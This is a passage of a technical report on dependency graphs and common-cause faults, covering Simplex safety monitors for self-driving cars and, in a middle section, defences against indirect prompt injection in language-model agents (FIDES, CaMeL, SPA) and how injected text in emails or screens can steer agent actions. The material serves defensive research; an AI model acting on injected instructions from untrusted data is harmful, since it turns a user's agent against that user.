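The absence of a path from M to S also does not show that they fail independently. With the invented figures from earlier, S misses about 1.1 obstacles in 10,000, including those the lidar misses. Making M miss every obstacle would not change that rate. But if we learn that S has missed an obstacle, the chance that M missed it too rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11, because a lidar fault may have affected both.

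For M and S to fail independently, they must share no upstream components, counting each as upstream of itself, and the private disturbances must be statistically independent of one another. The outputs of M and S then depend on separate sets of independent quantities, so they are independent too. The car fails the first condition because L is upstream of both, and heavy rain can violate the second. Rushby points out that majority voting among redundant components requires their failures to be very nearly independent. He considers this assumption reasonable for physical faults in hardware but more questionable for design faults in software.

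### Paths that carry nothing

The converse of the result is false. A path shows only that an effect is possible, because a component may read a value and never act on it.

A path can also be harmless even when every arrow on it is real. Suppose a recorder saves M's obstacle list with a time stamp, and a health check reads only the time stamp to make sure the recorder is still running. M changes the record, and the record affects the health check, but M does not affect the time stamp. Drawing the list and the time stamp as separate nodes would remove the path.

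The software packages of Debian, a free operating system, provide a documented case. Each of the thousands of packages declares what it needs. *Strong Dependencies between Software Components*, by Abate, Boender and colleagues, studies the resulting graph. Its arrows run from a package to those it names, the reverse of the direction used here, and they represent installation requirements rather than the spread of faults. In one example, package p needs either q or r, but r declares a conflict with p. The graph has an arrow from p to r, yet the two can never be installed together.

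Abate and colleagues therefore define a strong dependency. A package p strongly depends on q if p can be installed and every working installation that contains p also contains q. In the example, p strongly depends on q, although p's declaration presents q as optional. Counting declared arrows can mislead in the other direction too. About half of the 22,311 packages in Debian 5.0 name the standard C library directly, but 20,126 cannot be installed without it.

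In this graph, a missing path from p to q still proves that p does not strongly depend on q. Any working installation that contains p keeps working if we delete every package that p cannot reach along the arrows. The remaining packages still have what they need, because p can reach whatever they rely on, and deleting packages cannot create a conflict. The result is a working installation that contains p but not q.

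Treating every path as dangerous therefore rejects some safe designs but lets no dangerous one through, as long as all the arrows are there.

### The same guarantee in computer security

Security researchers have a similar guarantee called noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982 for computers that several groups of people share. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. For any sequence of commands, the second group must see the same thing whether the computer runs the whole sequence or skips the first group's commands.

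The proof above covers one cycle, whereas noninterference covers a whole history of behaviour. If a component stores M's list and reacts to it ten cycles later, comparing single cycles will not reveal the effect. One remedy is to draw a copy of every component for each cycle, with arrows from stored values to the later copies that read them. If no path leads from any copy of M to any copy of S, the proof applies to the whole history.

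Noninterference depends on how a system behaves rather than how its graph is drawn. A component that ignores its input satisfies the definition even if the graph shows an arrow into it. The absence of a path is therefore one way to establish noninterference, but a system can have the property even when a path exists.

The same idea applies both to keeping secrets and to guarding against bad data. For secrecy, the first group holds confidential information and the second is the public. For integrity, which is what matters in the car, the first group is the untrusted source and the second is the component that must not go wrong.

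### When the graph forms as the system runs

A language-model agent carries out a request by calling tools, such as programs that read email or make payments. Nobody can draw its dependency graph in advance, because the model usually chooses each call after reading the results of the previous ones. Those results may contain text from strangers that the model may treat as instructions, which is called indirect prompt injection.

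The model reads everything in its context as one stream of text, and any part of it may influence the next call. A conservative graph therefore has an arrow from each item in the context to every later call. Once the agent has read an email from a stranger, the graph has a path from the stranger to everything the agent does next.

Information-flow control tracks these paths as they form. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) label each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from several pieces of data is untrusted if any of them is. A second label records who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both.

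Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks the labels against a policy. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision and its details are trusted. Another allows a message only if all its recipients may read the contents. If the labels are right, a call is trusted only when no path leads to it from an untrusted source, so checking that a call is trusted also checks that no such path exists. The check does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

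Labels alone would make most agents useless, since the first outside email an agent read would block every consequential action after it. FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. FIDES stores the emails in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model calls a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools, to summarise the emails, and FIDES stores the summary in another variable. The planning model then sends that variable to the colleague. Strangers may have influenced the summary, but not the decision to send it or the choice of recipient.

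For some tasks, the planning model needs information about the contents, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. A policy may then accept the answer even though it comes from an untrusted source, because a single bit is unlikely to contain a harmful instruction.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind also presented in 2025, fixes the plan earlier. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls a quarantined model whenever the program needs something from untrusted text. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and a short policy function checks the tags at each tool call. One policy function allows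 a password change only if the new password comes from a trusted source.

CaMeL thus restores much of the fixed graph that the proof requires, because the program exists before any untrusted text arrives. That text can change a variable's value but cannot add a step. CaMeL is less flexible than FIDES, however, because its planning model never sees the contents of variables. The planning model in FIDES can choose to read them, after which its context counts as untrusted.

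### How well the labels work

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, and 36 attacker goals planted in the data. With GPT-4o as the model, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an undefended agent. FIDES without its policy checks allowed 21, because the planning model could still read untrusted variables and act on them. With the checks on, none succeeded.

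That zero comes after a manual review; the benchmark recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. Across the systems they tested, the researchers found that the benchmark had counted as successes some attempts that the policy blocked, some actions that the policy allowed, and some attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's steps or leaking anything. They also labelled a field as untrusted whenever at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This is a fair way to test the mechanism, but someone who installs an agent in an office doesn't have a list of the fields that attacks will use.

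The checks also prevented legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| undefended | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| undefended design with labels and checks added | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted text recovers some of the performance lost to the checks, except in travel, where many tools are allowed to run on untrusted data anyway and GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41 to 68 per cent. Many of the remaining banking failures were intentional, because they involved reading a file and following the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

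*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all of AgentDojo's injections with comparable task performance. "Comparable" looks generous, because *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss from defences of this type at up to 30 per cent. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. On 22 others, both CaMeL and their extended version failed because the plan did not do what the user wanted. A better planner would probably recover some of those, but not the 17 tasks that both systems blocked.

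Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the FIDES researchers, argue that such comparisons are unfair to the defences, because an agent without guarantees has to ask a person before each consequential action in practice. They therefore count only the tasks that an agent finishes without asking. With the model o3-mini, a plain agent finished 24.3 per cent of tasks this way, and FIDES finished 50.1 per cent. Their own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1 per cent by telling the planning model about the labels and policies, so it could avoid steps that the checks would block. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email contains ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of ten separate actions.

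### Checking the plan before it runs

A complete plan can be checked before the agent acts. Nikolaou and colleagues convert CaMeL's program into a graph of possible steps and use a model checker to search it for violations. If the program contains a loop, the graph allows any number of repetitions, so the checker may reject a safe plan. They tried to reproduce 28 CaMeL policies and could decide 22 of them from the plan alone. The other six depend on facts available only at runtime, such as who can currently read a shared file.

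The model checker also covers requirements unrelated to information flow. A security team might require that an agent never disconnect a computer from the network without approval, or that every incident ticket it opens is eventually resolved or passed on. No check on a single tool call can detect that a later step is missing. In one test, which the researchers designed to go beyond what CaMeL can express, the model checker caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one.

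*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) deals with agents that keep information between requests. An agent might save an invoice containing a fraudster's account number on Monday, then be asked to pay it on Tuesday. SPA stores the invoice with its untrusted label and later shows the planning model only a description of it, so the label is still attached when the payment is checked. Attacks succeeded 0.0 per cent of the time on AgentDojo and 0.2 per cent on a version with several linked requests. But enforcing the labels reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that SPA completed from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. Girrens and Wang attribute this mainly to legitimate tasks in which an action has to depend on outside data, as paying an invoice does.

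They also disagree with Nikolaou and colleagues about how to handle rejected plans. CaMeLoT sends the planning model an explanation of the violation, and the model tries again. SPA stops, so that a planner cannot keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes.

### What labels leave open

Developers can forget to assign labels, and a missing label has the same effect as an arrow missing from a drawing of the graph. FIDES has been an experimental feature of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, since May 2026. It treats any unlabeled tool as trusted and public, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

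The opposite problem is too many labels. Since a model may draw on anything in its context, the cautious rule spreads each label to everything that follows. Eventually every item carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion. One proposal is to replace yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. Like replacing a plain arrow with a probability, this gives up the certainty that made a missing path useful. Tracking fewer dependencies by storing data in variables keeps the certainty, but *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that this can slow an agent considerably.

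FIDES also enforces a weaker property than noninterference. It controls the data that goes into a tool call, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about a secret document that influenced those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because full noninterference would essentially forbid an agent to do anything publicly visible after reading anything secret.

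Even a perfectly enforced policy does not make the permitted content true. In the email example, the policy allows untrusted text in the body of the message, so a misleading email can produce a misleading summary, which FIDES then delivers to the right person. Requiring a trusted summary would prevent this, but then the agent could not summarise outside email at all. The yes-or-no answers raise a similar problem. Twenty of them can select one of about a million alternatives, and sometimes a single answer is enough to do harm, as when it determines whether a vehicle brakes.

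The gap is wider for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents by having the planner write in advance a branch for every situation it expects. The system kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. Screen content cannot add a branch to the plan, but it still determines which branch the agent takes, and misleading content can make it take the wrong one. Policies help less here than with email, because a tool that sends a message has a known purpose, whereas a click may log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues therefore fall back on comparing several sources of evidence about the screen, which lowers the risk but gives no guarantee. A later defence paper, *Securing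 Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), still lists checking the meaning of free-form content inside a valid request as an open problem.

Labels also don't protect against a planning model's mistakes or against harmful content in a source marked as trusted. In one of the FIDES tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if any bank transaction looked suspicious. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, which were untrusted, but left the amounts and dates visible. The model decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. Every label was correct, and the policy allowed the change.

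## Which outputs of a learned component may a safety monitor read?

A car's safety monitor would be safest if it read no outputs of learned components. If the monitor S reads only lidar data, no learned component is upstream of it, so none can change what it reports. Perception Simplex comes close to this design. Its monitor offers a guarantee that nobody can give for a learned detector, but it also brakes for harmless obstacles in the next lane, so its designers want to give it more information.

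The monitor finds obstacles with an existing geometric algorithm called Depth Clustering. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, worked out which obstacles the algorithm is certain to find. A spinning lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each tilted at a fixed angle, so at any instant the stack produces a column of points. The algorithm starts with the lowest point, which it assumes is on the road, and calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next. The slope is close to zero along a flat road and 90 degrees up the back of a truck. Where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one step to the next, the algorithm marks that point and every point above it as part of an obstacle.

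Suppose at least two beams hit the back of the truck. The line from the last road point to the first truck point has some slope α between 0 and 90 degrees, and the line from there to the second truck point has a slope of 90 degrees. The slope changes by α and then by 90 − α. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one of them must be 45 degrees or more, far above the 10-degree threshold. This argument doesn't depend on what the obstacle is, so it holds even for a type of trailer missing from M's training data. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm still finds it as long as α exceeds 10 degrees.

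The beams spread out with distance, so a more distant obstacle has to be taller for enough of them to hit it, which gives the bound kx + b. For the main lidar on Waymo's cars, the minimum height stays below half a metre throughout the sensor's 75-metre range, although the straight-line bound is slightly higher. Bansal and colleagues extend the analysis to slanted obstacles, sloping roads, small errors in the measured distance, and obstacles with a gap underneath, such as a trailer.

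The monitor's task is also simpler than M's. It does not need to classify obstacles or separate neighbouring ones, because a car that stays out of the whole occupied area avoids every obstacle in it. The monitor may place an obstacle too close, which makes the ride somewhat less comfortable, but it must not place one much too far away. In their tests, Bansal and colleagues allowed it to overestimate the distance by 10 centimetres plus 5 per cent, and required it to cover at least 75 per cent of the obstacle's width as seen from the car.

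The guarantee has conditions. The laser light must return to the sensor, and by a rule of thumb in the paper, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The obstacle must be wide enough for the beams to hit, about 17 centimetres at 75 metres. At least one point must land on the road in front of it, so for the main lidar on Waymo's cars, the analysis excludes obstacles closer than about 7 metres. The obstacle must be standing still or moving away, and the car must stay below a speed limit that depends on the detection range and the brakes. The proof covers only the step that separates road from obstacles, not the later steps that group points and filter out false detections.

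### Testing the lidar detector

Bansal and colleagues ran the detector on recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset, in which people have drawn a box around every obstacle. They chose 16 clear-weather scenes at random from the 202 in the validation set. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, of which 7,565 were far enough away to meet the conditions and posed a risk of collision. The detector found 7,402 of these by the automatic criteria, and the researchers inspected the remaining 163 candidate misses by hand.

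None of the 163 apparent detection failures was upheld. In 153 cases, the box in the dataset was larger than the obstacle or offset from it, so a good detection seemed to fall short. The other 10 cases involved one vehicle in consecutive frames. The detector had found it but split it into several pieces, one of which was too far away to count.

Finding no misses among 7,565 obstacles would put the true miss rate below about 1 in 2,500, at 95 per cent confidence, if the obstacles were independent trials. The evidence is weaker than that because the same vehicle appears in frame after frame. The researchers were also judging their own system, and they re-examined only its apparent failures. But the guarantee rests on geometry, and the recordings are mainly a check that ordinary streets meet its conditions. The result is encouraging on that question for clear weather. The test counted only misses,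 so it does not give a false detection rate.

The researchers then tested the whole arrangement in simulation, with Baidu's Apollo software driving a car towards a stopped vehicle at various speeds and starting distances. In 800 of the 2,400 runs, they deleted the vehicle from the object list that Apollo sent to the monitor. In another 800, the car braked from the start, which is the best that any monitor could do. Below the speed limit, these two sets of runs had the same outcomes. Above it, the car that relied on the monitor collided more often, as expected from the analysis. The monitor's detector took 7 milliseconds per scan on average and 38 at worst, while one stage of Apollo's own detection took 69 milliseconds on average.

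### The list that the monitor already reads

The experiment shows that S does not rely on the lidar alone. If it did, there would be no reason to delete anything from Apollo's list. Whenever either list of obstacles changes, S checks the obstacles on its own list one at a time. It skips any that M's list already covers, and brakes if the car might hit one of the others before it could stop.

Bansal and colleagues consider a deer that jumps in front of the car. If M misses the deer, S brakes. Once M reports the deer, S releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. Their reason is that S cannot plan a path. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another car, and only the learned software has the information to compare the two.

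The guarantee therefore covers obstacles that M fails to report, but not those that M reports and the car hits anyway. If M listed a concrete block but classified it as a plastic bag, the planner might drive straight at it, and S would do nothing. In the fatal crash with the pedestrian whose classification kept changing, this monitor would have braked only if she was missing from the list it received.

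The graph can therefore omit the arrow from M to S only for the property "the car does not hit an obstacle that M has missed". It must include the arrow for the broader property "the car does not hit an obstacle", because an entry in M's list can switch off the braking. Perception Simplex already lets a learned output cancel a reason to brake, and its guarantee still holds because it is limited to the narrower property.

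### Three classes of function

Synergistic Simplex, published in May 2026, adds the disputed arrow from the lane detector B to S. (It also adds a link in the other direction, through which S can ask the driving software to plan a new route instead of stopping.)

When S has lane boundaries, it divides the view into three zones. It brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, as before, but only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and it ignores anything farther to the side. Perception Simplex in effect treats the whole view as the car's own lane.

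To decide which learned outputs S may use in this way, Bansal and colleagues sort them by their position relative to M.

| Class | Definition | Example | May S depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent | no path joins it to M in either direction | B, the lane detector | yes |
| upstream | a path leads from it to M | E, the feature encoder | no |
| downstream | a path leads from M to it | a module that refines M's obstacle list | no, pending further analysis |

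Because the graph has no loops, every learned function other than M belongs to exactly one class. The rule applies only when S would *depend* on the output in Sha's sense, so S may still use an unusual pattern in E's features as an extra reason to brake.

Taken literally, the definition makes the lidar L an upstream function too, since a path runs from L to M. By the argument against reading E, S could not read the lidar either and would have no data. Bansal and colleagues avoid this by sorting only the functions of the learned software and separately assuming that no sensor fails. L and E occupy similar places in the graph, and the rule treats them differently because L is assumed to be correct.

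### What the theorems say

In this model, each component is either faulty or not, and a fault crosses each arrow with a fixed probability. The paper calls these probabilities f1, f2 and f3, but it reuses the symbols, so f1 refers to the arrow from B to A in one proof and the arrow from M to A in another. This report names each probability after its two components instead. f_BA is the chance that a fault in B makes the driving command A faulty, f_MA is the chance that a fault in M does, and f_BS is the chance that a fault in B makes the monitor S faulty.

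S is assumed to have no faults of its own, so it can become faulty only through the new link. A fault in M reaches A only if S is also faulty. The table gives the probability that A is faulty in each case.

| Faulty components | No monitor | Monitor reads lidar only | Monitor also reads lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | f_BA | f_BA | f_BA |
| M | f_MA | 0 | 0 |
| B and M | f_BA + f_MA − f_BA·f_MA | f_BA | f_BA + f_MA·f_BS − f_BA·f_MA·f_BS |

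The last entry combines two routes to a faulty command. B's fault can reach A directly, with probability f_BA, or M's fault can reach A while B's fault disables S, with probability f_MA·f_BS. Adding these probabilities double-counts the cases in which both routes occur, so the last term subtracts them once.

Theorem 2 gives the zero at the right of the row for M. If M is faulty and B is correct, a monitor that reads lanes still protects the car completely, because S receives no wrong information and works as it did before. The result holds for any values of the probabilities, but it covers only the case where B is correct.

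Theorem 3 covers the bottom row, where B and M are both faulty. There, the monitor that reads lanes is at least as good as no monitor and at most as good as the lidar-only monitor, because f_BS lies between 0 and 1. The last entry equals the lidar-only monitor's entry when f_BS is 0 and the no-monitor entry when f_BS is 1.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that f_BA = 0.3, f_MA = 0.8 and f_BS = 0.5. With both detectors faulty and no monitor, the command is faulty with probability 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.86. The lidar-only monitor reduces this to 0.30. If the monitor also uses lane information, the probability is 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.58.

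### Is the added risk marginal?

Bansal and colleagues write that their design "tolerates a marginally higher overall system risk" when both detectors fail. In the example, the probability almost doubles, from 0.30 to 0.58. The link cancels half of the 0.56 reduction in risk that the lidar-only monitor provided.

When both detectors are faulty, the car loses a share f_BS of the monitor's protection, which is why the loss is half here. The lidar-only monitor removes f_MA(1 − f_BA), the link restores f_MA·f_BS(1 − f_BA), and dividing the second by the first leaves f_BS. The loss is small if a wrong lane rarely misleads S and total if it always does. The theorem does not limit f_BS, and the paper does not measure it.

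The word "marginal" is easier to defend if we also count how rarely both detectors fail together. If each is faulty in 1 situation out of 1,000 and they fail independently, both fail together in one situation per million. With the lidar-only monitor, A is faulty in about 300 situations per million, always because of lanes. The link adds only 0.28 situations per million.

However, those 300 failures are of a kind that S was never meant to prevent, such as drifting out of the lane. For missed obstacles alone, M's faults reach the command 800 times in a million situations without a monitor, never with the lidar-only monitor, and 0.4 times in a million with the monitor that reads lane information. The last rate is low because both faults must occur, and the probability of that is then multiplied by f_MA·f_BS. The monitor that reads lanes is therefore worse than the lidar-only one but still removes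 nearly all of the danger.

This favourable result holds only if faults in B and M are statistically independent, which the graph rule does not establish. If a tenth of M's faults came with a fault in B, for instance because both use the same encoder, they would fail together 100 times in a million situations. The number of missed obstacles that reach the command would rise from 0.4 to 40, even though the graph and the three probabilities would be unchanged.

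### What the model leaves out

The first row of the table is the same for all three designs. If B is faulty and M is correct, the model gives f_BA whether or not S reads lanes, and f_BS does not appear. So a faulty monitor does no harm as long as M is correct.

That is reasonable for missed obstacles, because if M has listed every real obstacle, it doesn't matter that S would have overlooked one. But S can also detect an obstacle that isn't there, for example by mistaking a patch of road for one. M's list has no matching entry, so S treats the patch as an obstacle that M has missed. S releases the throttle if B correctly places the patch in the next lane, but brakes hard if B wrongly places it in the car's own lane, perhaps with a truck close behind. In the Perception Simplex simulations, Bansal and colleagues found that false detections caused some unnecessary braking.

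The model cannot represent this because it gives each component a single yes-or-no fault. Separate labels for missed and false obstacles, as in FPTC, would solve this. The omission also affects the comparison between the designs, because engineers want the link in order to reduce needless braking, which is not in the equations. The theorems can therefore show the link's drawbacks but not this benefit, for which the evidence comes from simulation.

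### Why upstream and downstream outputs are different

Theorem 4 concerns a link from E to S. Perception Simplex has no such link, so if E and M are both faulty, S still catches the missed obstacle and the probability of a faulty command is zero. If S depends on E, a fault in E can disable S while M's fault reaches A. The probability of a faulty command is then f_MA·f_ES, where f_ES is the chance that a fault in E makes S faulty. If f_MA is 0.8 and f_ES is 0.5, the probability is 0.4. Bansal and colleagues prohibit the link because it breaks the guarantee of zero probability.

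Cut sets give a more intuitive reason. The car fails to brake only if M and S both miss the obstacle. If S reads E, one fault in E can cause both misses, since E also feeds M. {E} is then a cut set by itself, so the monitor no longer protects against a single fault in the learned software. If S reads B instead, the smallest cut set made of learned components is {B, M}, which takes two separate faults. If S reads only the lidar, no combination of faults in E, M and B can prevent braking.

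The rule thus distinguishes links that let a single fault in a learned component cause a missed obstacle from links where it takes two. This distinction is sensible, and engineers often require a system to survive any single fault, but the lidar-only monitor meets a higher standard. The claim that Synergistic Simplex preserves the guarantee of Perception Simplex is true of the guarantee as written. But Perception Simplex also caught M's misses when the lanes were wrong as well, which the written guarantee did not cover.

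Bansal and colleagues give no theorem for downstream functions. They argue that a link from such a function back to S would create a loop, which their model does not allow, and that the analysis would then have to follow faults from one cycle to the next. They leave this for future work.

In the six-part drawing of the car, though, a link of this kind need not create a loop. Suppose a new module C refines M's obstacle list and passes it to A. Adding an arrow from C to S gives the path M → C → S → A, which has no loop. A loop appears only if S also sends something back to C or M, as it does when it triggers replanning in the learned software. A simpler reason to reject the link applies whether or not there is a loop. The link creates a path from M to S, so a single fault in M could cause both the missed obstacle and the monitor's failure to detect it. {M} would be a cut set, just as {E} is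 for the upstream link.

### The driving experiments

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane link in CARLA, a driving simulator. The learned software was TransFuser++, a neural network that produces a path and a target speed from camera and lidar data. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) introduced TransFuser++, which ranked first on two CARLA benchmarks at the time.

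To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded the network's driving commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. The fault therefore lasts for the whole run, which makes it more like a detector that never learned to recognise the object than like a flipped bit. The roads had no other traffic, and the weather was clear.

The obstacle stood in the car's own lane in the first experiment and in the neighbouring lane, close to the boundary, in the second. The researchers ran each of the three designs ten times in each experiment, for a total of 60 runs.

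| Design | Obstacle in lane: collisions | Obstacle near lane: collisions | Obstacle near lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | 10 of 10 runs | none | 10 of 10 | 10.53 s |
| monitor reads lidar only | none | none | 1 of 10 | 15.30 s |
| monitor also reads lanes | none | none | 7 of 10 | 15.14 s |

In the second experiment, adding lane information to the lidar monitor raised the share of completed routes from 0.1 to 0.7, because the car often released the throttle instead of making an emergency stop. Trip times with the two monitors were nearly equal, about 50% longer than without a monitor, but the lidar-only time comes from a single completed run. Neither monitor completed a route in the first experiment, because the researchers ended each run once the car had braked to a full stop.

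The monitor that reads lanes still stopped the car in three of the ten runs. Bansal and colleagues explain that it braked when the lane output showed the obstacle reaching slightly into the car's lane. If the obstacle stood in the same place each time, the lane estimate or the car's position must have varied enough to change the decision. Any error in these three runs was a safe one, because it made the car stop.

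The absence of collisions is limited evidence that the new link is safe. In the second experiment, even the car without a monitor never hit anything, because the obstacle was not in its way. The first experiment shows that the monitor brakes when it should if it has correct lanes, but the researchers assumed throughout that lane detection was correct and never injected a fault into it. None of the 60 runs combined a missed obstacle straight ahead with a misplaced lane boundary, which is the case in which the link could cause a collision.

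They could test this with the same equipment by repeating the first experiment with the lane boundaries shifted by half a metre, then one metre, then two. This would show how large an error S can tolerate before it stops braking. Combined with a record of how often B makes errors of each size, the results would give an estimate of f_BS.

### The reply that a lane fault is unsafe anyway

Bansal and colleagues anticipate the objection and argue that the monitor's reliance on lane detection introduces no new failure modes. Perception Simplex guarantees safety only when the sole fault is in obstacle detection. A car that misjudges its lane may drift into oncoming traffic whatever its monitor reads, so a lane fault already puts the car outside the guarantee. They compare lane detection to the brakes, which every Simplex design for a car assumes are working, and add that it is a comparatively mature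 technology.

The first part is correct about the formal guarantee. Theorem 2 requires B to be right, as did the guarantee it extends.

The comparison with brakes is less convincing. No monitor can stop the car if the brakes fail, so a designer loses nothing by assuming that they work. But a monitor depends on correct lane detection only if it reads the detected lanes. A monitor that ignores them can still stop the car for an obstacle ahead when lane detection fails.

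Reading lanes also introduces a new failure mode. Suppose M misses a stopped car straight ahead and B places it in the next lane. The lidar-only monitor brakes. At 10 metres per second, with the deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared used in the Perception Simplex simulations, the vehicle stops in about 7 metres. The monitor that reads lanes releases the throttle but does not brake. If the vehicle then loses half a metre per second every second, it needs 100 metres to stop. The same two faults therefore lead to a safe stop in the first design and probably to a collision in the second, a difference that Theorem 3 allows.

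The reply also assumes that a lane fault is dangerous even without the link, which in the model means f_BA is greater than zero. If f_BA were zero, Perception Simplex would protect the car completely even with B and M both faulty. Adding the link from B would then raise the probability of a faulty command from zero to f_MA·f_BS, and the argument of Theorem 4 would rule it out for the same reason it rules out the link from E.

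In a conventional car, where the planner steers by the detected lanes, f_BA is not zero, but it may be small for particular errors. If a detected boundary jumps sideways for a single frame, it may hardly affect the steering, which responds gradually, but it could make S release the brakes at the wrong moment.

In TransFuser++, the lane output seems to have almost no effect on the driving. The encoder turns the sensor data into a grid of features, which several decoders read. One decoder produces a map of the road from above, with the lane markings, and another produces boxes around vehicles. These auxiliary tasks, which were already in the earlier version of the network described in *TransFuser* (2022), give the encoder more to learn from during training. Another decoder produces the path from the encoder's features, without using the finished lane map. It also receives target points from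 a route map, spaced about 30 metres apart in the centre of the lane.

Jaeger and colleagues show that the lane map and the path can disagree. In one night-time scene, their reproduction of the original TransFuser drew the road quite accurately but planned a path into the opposing lane, because it steered straight for a distant target point. TransFuser++ changes the step between encoder and decoder to make such errors rarer, but it still does not compute the path from the lane map. An error in the lane decoder can therefore leave the steering unaffected. In the one system on which Bansal and colleagues tested the link, such an error would be harmless until somebody connected the lane map to the monitor.

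The same design weakens the rule that S stays silent once M reports an obstacle, because the vehicle boxes are also a side output. A box around a stopped car does not mean that the path decoder has accounted for the car.

A fault upstream in the encoder could corrupt both the lane map and the path, and the reply would apply. But the vehicle boxes come from the same encoder, so an encoder fault could also make M miss the obstacle.

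There is still a practical argument for the link. An operator would be tempted to switch off a monitor that stops the car in nine runs out of ten for an obstacle beside its lane, and without a monitor every miss by M can reach the brakes unchecked. A monitor that reads lanes is clearly better than no monitor, even with f_BS at 0.5. The case for it then depends on how often the lane and obstacle outputs are wrong together, which has to be measured.

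## Can components with no path between them fail together?

How often the lane detector B and the obstacle detector M are wrong together depends partly on what lies upstream of both. In the drawing so far, the feature encoder E feeds only M. Suppose it also feeds B, as it would if one neural network produced both outputs. The arrow E → B creates no path between B and M in either direction, so B still counts as independent in the graph sense and the monitor S may read it. But one bad set of features from E can now corrupt the lane boundaries and the obstacle list at the same time.

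Engineers distinguish cascading failures, in which one component's failure makes another fail, from common-cause failures, in which several components fail because of one shared event or root cause. No path connects B and M, so a failure in one cannot cascade to the other. They can still fail from a common cause if they share an ancestor, which is a component upstream of both.

Some invented figures show how this affects the rule. A fault in E corrupts M with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.5. As before, f_MA is 0.8 and f_BS is 0.5. At the moment considered here, a lane fault alone is harmless, so f_BA is 0. If S ignores B, the driving command A cannot fail, because S catches whatever M misses. If S reads B, the command fails when E corrupts both M and B, the lane fault misleads S, and M's fault reaches A. Adding the link from B to S therefore raises the probability that an encoder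 fault makes the command fail from 0 to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.10.

The general formula takes three steps, all starting from a fault in E.

1. If B stays correct, S is correct too and blocks any fault in M. The command can therefore fail only if E corrupts B, which has probability f_EB.
2. Once B is faulty, its fault reaches A directly with probability f_BA.
3. If it does not, which has probability 1 − f_BA, the command still fails when E has also corrupted M, the lane fault disables S, and M's fault reaches A. These three have a joint probability of f_EM·f_MA·f_BS.

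The probability of a faulty command is therefore

f_EB[f_BA + f_EM·f_MA·f_BS(1 − f_BA)].

Without the link it is f_EB·f_BA, so the link is responsible for the rest.

The formula treats the corruption of M and the corruption of B as independent once E has a fault. The result may be too low, since a badly garbled grid of features would probably harm both. If the same half of E's faults corrupted both M and B, the 0.10 would become 0.20.

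### A stricter condition

Bansal and colleagues forbid a direct link from E to S because it lets an encoder fault disable the monitor while M is also wrong. The same argument rules out the path E → B → S, which acts like a direct arrow with probability f_EB·f_BS, or 0.25 here. When E and M are both faulty, the command fails with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, whereas with the lidar-only monitor that probability would be zero. The encoder is again a cut set by itself.

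A stricter condition closes the gap by requiring that no fallible component able to corrupt M, including M itself, has a path to S. Bansal and colleagues do not state this condition, but it can be inferred from their fault model. It rules out the direct link from E, the indirect link through B, and the links from functions downstream of M. S can still read the lidar, because their model assumes that sensors do not fail.

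Suppose one component fails. If it can corrupt M, it has no path to S, so S stays correct and catches the miss. If it cannot corrupt M, M stays correct and there is no miss to catch. A single fault therefore cannot both cause a missed obstacle and stop the monitor from catching it. Two separate faults still can, for instance one in M and one in a lane detector with its own encoder.

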